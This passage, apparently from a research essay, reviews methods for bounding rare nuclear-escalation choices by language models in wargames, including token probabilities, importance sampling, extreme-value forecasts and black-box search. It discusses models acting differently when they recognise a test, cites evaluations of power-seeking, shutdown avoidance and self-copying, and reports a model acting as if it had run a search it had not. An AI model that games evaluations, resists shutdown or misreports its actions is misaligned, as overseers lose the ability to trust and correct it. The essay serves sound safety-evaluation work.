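It is hard to say how much weaker, but an overt cue can have a large effect. Chupilkin asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to order a full-scale war. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered the overall average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's own average fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's went from 26.8 to 0.06. Someone who saw only the second figure would think that Gemini almost never favours war.

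The experiment concerned war in general, not nuclear use. The added sentence also hints at which answer the tester would like, so a model's private suspicion might have less effect than the sentence did. Chupilkin doesn't claim that the models were deceiving anyone.

Test awareness could also raise the rate of nuclear choices. Touchent's prompt openly describes an academic game, and a model may launch more readily in a game where nobody can die than in a real crisis. Since we don't know whether test awareness raises or lowers the rate, we can't correct for it simply by adding a safety margin.

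### The dispute over what the simulations measure

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, trace escalation to the models' training data. They argue that the published literature on nuclear strategy leans "toward coercive strategies, deterrence theory, and the instrumental logic of nuclear signaling", and contains much less about accepting defeat or ending a war. Official statements add to this bias. Deterrence works only if adversaries believe the threats, so governments publicly overstate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while the doubts they express in private rarely reach the training data.

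League and Dawson hypothesise that escalation comes from the objectives of the game rather than from the training data. If the training data are responsible, a model's rate should carry over fairly well from one game to another. But if objectives are responsible, a bound based on zero nuclear choices in a game without set goals could mislead badly, because a defence ministry will almost certainly give its model goals.

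Touchent's data suggest that neither explanation is enough. Every model was told to win, yet when the prompt was in English and the sides were level, Opus never launched and GPT-5.2 always did, so the objective can't explain the difference. Training on strategic literature doesn't obviously explain it either, since the big developers presumably use much the same texts. But Opus went from 0% to 90% when its side was losing, with the same training and the same instruction to win. The launch rate therefore depends on both the model and the situation, and the two interact.

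Later training may also affect the rate of nuclear choices. Payne suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers shape the model, may encourage escalation, and Panda and Reddie find this reasonable. But Rivera and colleagues found that GPT-4-Base, which lacked such training, took by far the most nuclear actions. This is evidence against Payne's suggestion, though it comes from only one old model.

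Panda and Reddie also object to calling these exercises wargames. They argue that a wargame studies human judgement, while language models playing each other provide data only about language models. This is a good objection to using the results to predict how presidents would behave, but it hardly affects a bound on a model's own choices, which requires data about language models. League and Dawson reply that people and AI systems may make future decisions together, which would make the model's part worth studying in its own right.

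They are equally critical of simple repetition. Running one model through one game a thousand times gives a precise figure, but it doesn't remove any bias in the setup. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the game world, apparently because the model was reproducing history. A model might show restraint for the same reason in a simulated crisis that resembles a famous one, and that restraint might not carry over to a real crisis unlike anything in its training data.

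*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), a position paper, states that no current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) offers a way to express the limits of testing with an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between acceptable and elevated risk. For an ordinary benchmark, the most reassuring result is a count of zero.

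The same idea applies to the gap between test and use. Let *h* be the probability that a dangerous model would behave just like a safe one throughout the test, either because the test omits the conditions that set it off or because the model recognises the test. A clean result is then at least *h* times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one, so it can improve the odds by a factor of at most

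1/h

If *h* is 10% and the odds start out even, the probability that the model is safe can't rise above 91%, no matter how many runs are clean. Raising that limit requires reducing *h*, which means making the test more like the intended use.

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power deal with this by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular environment. An outsider can then check each step. For an advisory model, the count of nuclear choices would support one step, and other evidence would have to show that the tested prompts resemble the real ones and that human reviewers catch bad advice. A bound seems to belong in this kind of argument, because whoever writes the safety case must either provide the other evidence or state that it is missing.

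The case for running simulations anyway is strongest when they serve as stress tests. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, recommends wargames for work in which trial and error would be too risky, because officers can try out AI assistants in them at low risk. Stress tests also require less statistical evidence. Nine Portuguese launches are enough to show that Opus can recommend a strike when the sides are level, and researchers can start investigating that without knowing how often the situation occurs.

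Stress tests should cover the model together with its data, interface, operators and command structure, at the speed of real operations. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues for this in military target selection. A model that does well on a static benchmark may do much worse when people have seconds to judge thousands of outputs. Nuclear advice would involve fewer outputs, but the time pressure could be just as severe.

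### Checks before using a bound elsewhere

A bound should be reported with the population of prompts and the settings it covers. The clean English result above covers only Claude Opus 4.6 as served on 1 March 2026, at low reasoning effort and default temperature, advising the only nuclear power in a board game with the two sides level. It does not bound Claude's rate of nuclear use in general.

The prompts should come from the intended use where possible, for example from records of staff exercises, with the system prompt, documents and tools that the real system will have. Once the system is running, its operators can check whether the test covered what people ask. If 300 randomly chosen consultations all fall within the tested conditions, the share of consultations outside those conditions, *w*, is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that *w* is below 0.01% would take about 30,000 consultations,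 so this check will often limit the overall bound more than the test does.

Testers should also deliberately vary conditions in combination. Suppose someone had tested Opus in all four languages with Alpha winning, and in all three scenarios in English. They would have seen the launches in the losing scenario but missed the Portuguese ones with the sides level, because neither the language nor the scenario was enough alone to produce those launches. If a combination has a 30% launch rate, ten runs have a 97% chance of producing at least one launch. After running each combination ten times, testers can use the remaining budget for those that produce nuclear threats or come close to a launch. The conditions to vary include language, acting state, objective and answer format. Testers should also compare prompts with and without an overt sign of a test, as Chupilkin did.

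The team should report the worst combination beside the average. When the sides were evenly matched, Opus launched in 9 of 120 runs across the four languages. That is an average of 7.5%, with an upper bound of about 13%, and both figures are far below the 30% in Portuguese. The highest of many observed rates tends to be partly due to luck, so the team should also run that combination again and report the new count.

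## Estimating rates too small to sample directly

Showing that a nuclear rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs with no nuclear choice. That is feasible for short answers but not for long games, and rates of one in a billion are too small to bound this way for either. Researchers can estimate such rates from fewer runs by reading the model's token probabilities, sampling from an altered model in which the event is common, extrapolating from the riskiest prompts, or searching step by step for more severe outputs. None of these methods can guarantee a tighter upper bound than plain sampling without further assumptions, and nobody appears to have applied any of them to nuclear choices as of December 2026.

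### Reading the probability of the nuclear option

A model that answers a multiple-choice question computes a probability for every option letter before the software draws one. A tester who can see those probabilities doesn't have to wait for the letter for the nuclear option to come up. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a study of how AI agents choose their next action, describes giving each option a one-token label, such as A or B, and reading the labels' probabilities at the first position of the answer.

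If the model reasons before answering, the probability of the nuclear option depends on what it has written. The tester therefore samples *n* pieces of reasoning, z₁ to zₙ, and averages the probability after each:

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ P(nuclear | prompt, zᵢ)

This average estimates the same true rate as a count of nuclear choices, and it is at least as precise because it removes the randomness of sampling the final choice. Reading the probability without letting the model reason first would be quicker, but *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) points out that this is a different quantity.

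How much the tester gains depends on whether the model's reasoning settles its choice. Suppose the nuclear option has a probability of one in a million after every piece of reasoning. A hundred readings of that probability then reveal a rate that would take millions of runs to detect by counting. Now suppose that one piece of reasoning in a million concludes that a strike is necessary, which makes the nuclear letter almost certain, and that the letter is practically impossible after all the others. The true rate is still one in a million, but the average of a hundred readings will almost certainly be far below it.

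The second case seems more realistic for models that reason at length, since they have often made the decision before writing the final letter. The guaranteed bound has to allow for this case, so even if all *n* readings are practically zero, the 95% bound is still about 3/n, because the whole rate could come from reasoning that the tester never sampled.

Testers can look for near misses by checking the model's likely answer partway through its reasoning. *STEP* (2026) appends a short request for an answer after each reasoning step and reads the probability of every candidate. If the probability of the nuclear option rose to 1% midway and then fell back, the tester would know which steps to examine more closely. However, these probabilities show what the model would answer if it stopped at that step, not what it would answer after further reasoning. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026)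 defines a more relevant quantity, the distribution of final answers given the reasoning so far. Estimating it generally requires letting the model finish its reasoning many times from the same point.

Providers of closed models often withhold token probabilities. Several models on NDM Bench have open weights, so anyone with enough hardware can read their probabilities. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which had the lowest counts of nuclear use, are closed, so only their developers are sure to have access to these probabilities.

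Even with access, a reading can be wrong for several practical reasons:

- The probabilities have to reflect the sampling settings, since a top-p cutoff can exclude unlikely options altogether.
- An option may take more than one token. On Touchent's scale from 0 to 10, some models would write a launch as "1" followed by "0". The tester then has to multiply the two probabilities, or a harmless level 1 will count as a launch.
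- The first token may not match the written answer. *My Answer is C* (2024) found large mismatches in models trained to follow instructions, and warns especially about sensitive questions that models are likely to refuse. A model that is about to refuse still gives every letter some probability.
- Asking the model to state its probabilities is not a substitute. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* includes a prompt of this kind, but the numbers express how likely the model thinks each option is to be the best one, not how often it would choose it.

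### Sampling from an altered model

Importance sampling makes the event common and then corrects for having done so. The tester samples from an altered model that often chooses nuclear use and gives each nuclear answer a weight. If the altered model produces an answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, that answer counts as a thousandth of an event. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ [P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)] · hᵢ

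Here P(yᵢ) is the original model's probability of writing the full answer yᵢ, including any reasoning, and Q(yᵢ) is the altered model's. The last factor, hᵢ, is 1 if the answer is nuclear and 0 if not. If the altered model can produce every nuclear answer that the original can, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the true rate.

Suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000. In 500 plain runs, there is only a 5% chance of seeing any nuclear choice, and a single one would give an estimate of 0.2%, which is 20 times too high. Now suppose an altered model makes a nuclear choice in 10% of runs and raises the probability of every nuclear answer by the same factor of 1,000. About 50 of the 500 runs will be nuclear, each with a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate comes out near 1 in 10,000. Its relative error is

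√((1 − 0.1) / (0.1 · 500)) = 13%

Plain sampling would need about 556,000 runs for the same precision.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied the method to 313 harmful requests and five open models with safety training. They built the altered models by shifting each original model's internal activations away from refusal. For comparison, they sampled 10,000 answers to each request from each original model and generated one more by always choosing the most likely token. Another language model judged which answers were harmful.

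| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 | Requests that looked safe after one answer but were not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | about 260 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | about 227 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | about 195 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | about 82 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | about 55 |

Some of these requests may be in the table only because the judge wrongly flagged a safe answer. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 50,000, 18% of perfectly safe requests would have at least one flagged answer among 10,000 samples, the same share as Olmo's. But if the judge is equally reliable on all five models, false alarms can't explain the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B.

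Importance sampling matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. They could not check estimates for much rarer events against plain sampling, because 10,000 plain samples often contain none, and they left requests for which plain sampling found no events out of the comparison. One of their estimates is 5 in a trillion, for Phi-4 and a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender. Rewording that request raised the estimate to 0.15%. The lower estimate may be right for the original wording, but it is very little evidence of how Phi-4 treats the topic.

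Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, tested rarer events whose probabilities they could establish independently. They trained altered versions of two small models, GPT-2 and Gemma-2, and estimated the rates of more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion. For GPT-2 and events rarer than 1 in 10 million, estimates from 128 samples fell within a factor of about 16 of the true rate in 95% of repetitions, averaged over the events. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of one in a billion from one in a million, though an error that large would be unacceptable in many fields.

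#### Routes that the altered model avoids

The ideal weights in the example with 500 runs depend on the altered model amplifying every kind of nuclear answer equally. Suppose instead that the original model chooses nuclear use after reasoning about retaliation in 1 in 20,000 runs, and after misreading the situation in another 1 in 20,000. The altered model takes the first route in 10% of runs but the second in only one run in a million.

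In 1,999 out of 2,000 tests, the 500 samples will include no misreading, and the estimate will be about half the true rate, with a small margin of error. In the remaining test, a misreading will appear with a weight of 50 and push the estimate up to 10%, a thousand times too high. The method is unbiased because the rare, enormous overestimate balances all the underestimates, but someone who runs the test once will almost certainly get an underestimate. If misreading accounted for 99% of the true rate, the usual estimate would be 100 times too low and would look just as precise.

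Nothing in the sample reveals the problem. Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage" of routes that never appeared. Other search methods can also miss rare events. The method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly edits an answer and accepts or rejects each edit. When Yang and colleagues tried it on events with known rates below about 1 in 100,000, it found none of them.

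*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that altered models distort the mix of rare answers. The researchers sampled a billion answers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a tiny model by current standards, to collect true examples of behaviours with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10. They then compared these with the examples that altered models produced. Steering the activations, as Angell and colleagues do, took little computing but gave a mix far from the true one, and more computing barely helped. Training on true examples worked better, but the tester first has to find those examples by plain sampling. Larger models may behave differently, but there is no obvious reason why their rare answers would be easier to imitate.

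Long reasoning also makes the weights less stable. An answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so a 1% difference in the same direction at every token changes the weight of a 1,000-token answer by a factor of about 21,000. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, on models that answer without extended reasoning. They give formulas for reasoning models and conversations, but a 20-turn nuclear crisis would be a much harder case.

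A tester who wants a guaranteed bound has to include runs from the original model. If 500 of 1,000 runs come from the original and none includes a nuclear choice, the bound is 3/500, or 0.6%. Runs without a nuclear choice from the altered model can't lower this bound unless the tester makes an assumption about the routes that model takes.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered. A program starts many answers at once, pauses them at intervals and uses the model's internal activations to group them by how likely they seem to end in the event. It copies answers in small groups that seem likely to lead to the event and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the weights so that each group's total stays the same. If an unfinished answer that represents a thousandth of the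 probability becomes ten copies, each copy counts for a ten-thousandth.

The estimate is unbiased however the program groups the answers, so a poor grouping only makes it less precise. But the method helps little if the activations give no early sign of a strike. A sudden decision to strike in an answer that had looked harmless would be as hard to find as with plain sampling, and if the program did sample such an answer, its large weight could produce a big overestimate.

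GLM-4.7 would be a sensible first model on which to test estimates of the rate of nuclear choices. Its weights are open, and it made nearly 290 nuclear choices on NDM Bench, so the estimate can be checked against a known rate. A researcher could then try prompts on which the model has never chosen nuclear use.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

The methods described so far mostly estimate the rate for prompts a tester already has. Once a model is in use, people will write many more prompts, and some will be riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) predicts how risky the worst of these prompts will be.

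They start with the probability of the unwanted behaviour on each test prompt, then look only at the ten highest. Let *p* be the probability that just one prompt in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with records such as the highest flood in a century, suggests that for many distributions these values fall on a straight line after a transformation:

ln(1/n) = a · ψ + b, where ψ = −ln(−ln p)

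Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest values and extend the line to larger *n*.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the riskiest 1% have a nuclear rate of at least 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest 0.1% have a rate of at least 10⁻⁶. Moving from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 shrinks the size of the exponent from 8 to 6, which multiplies it by three quarters. The straight line means that each further factor of ten multiplies it by three quarters again. The worst of 10,000 prompts should then have a rate of about 10⁻⁴·⁵ (1 in 32,000), the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 2,400, and the worst of a million about 1 in 340. A model that looks extremely safe on 1,000 prompts could therefore have a noticeable rate on one prompt in a million.

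Jones and colleagues tested forecasts that extrapolated by up to three orders of magnitude, for example from 100 prompts to 90,000. In their main experiment, they measured how likely Claude models from 2024 and their base versions were to write a particular sentence with instructions for making a dangerous substance. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to the transformed values of all the prompts, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

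The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. So the method usually works tolerably well but sometimes fails badly, and it gives no margin of error to show which forecasts to distrust.

Another of their experiments is closer to a nuclear benchmark. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts, and measured the probability it gave to the misaligned option. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when a forecast is most useful.

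Applying this method to NDM Bench would require a usable probability for each prompt. Five answers per prompt can only give shares in multiples of 20%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's shares are all 0%, so there is nothing to fit a line to. A developer could use the token probabilities instead, but decisions made in the reasoning would cause the same problem as before. The ten highest values might also all come from one scenario, and the line would then describe variations on that scenario rather than new crises.

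Extrapolation gives an estimate rather than a bound, because it assumes that future prompts come from the same population as the test prompts and that the line continues beyond the test data. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains some detail that always leads to a strike. A test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of including none of these, and the ten highest values would then not reflect them.

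### Searching for more severe outputs step by step

Testers of closed models usually see only the output text. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only this text. It splits one very rare event into a chain of less rare ones.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. Their program sent 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest 10% of responses had at least 878 tokens. It then made small changes to the prompts behind those responses, keeping a change only if the new response also passed 878 tokens. The longest 10% of this second set had at least 1,719 tokens, and the longest 10% of a third set had at least 8,118. In the fourth set, about a third reached 20,000. Multiplying the shares gives

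0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.03%

The search took 3,700 prompts, in which plain sampling would have produced about one such response on average.

Eshra and colleagues tested only overlong and repetitive output, using prompts that are essentially random strings of tokens. A second model supplies the tokens, and changing that model shifted some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. They stress that their estimates do not show how often such output occurs in real use. The method agreed with plain sampling in the four cases where they compared the two, but they make no claim about its accuracy at rates too low to check by plain sampling.

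A nuclear version would need realistic crises that a program can change in small steps, and a scale of severity. Touchent's scale could serve, since level 9 is arming the weapons and level 10 is launching them. However, Eshra and colleagues note that tied scores can bias the estimate, and a scale with 11 levels would produce ties constantly. Payne's scale, which has 30 rungs, would be somewhat better.

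The search also assumes that prompts leading to severe outputs lie close to prompts leading to slightly less severe ones. If a model jumps straight from diplomacy to a strike, the program may discard the relevant prompts in the first round, and the estimate will be too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro may make such jumps. On NDM Bench, Jensen and colleagues found that it chose both no escalation (58% of answers) and nuclear use more often than any other model.

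Eshra and colleagues present their method as an answer to a weakness in OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates very rare events imprecisely. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) simulate deployment by taking real conversations with an earlier model, having the new model write the next reply, and counting the failures. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million. They propose sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, which is importance sampling applied to prompts.

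Their largest error, however, came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A better method for rare events would have estimated the simulated rate more precisely, but it would not have corrected this error.
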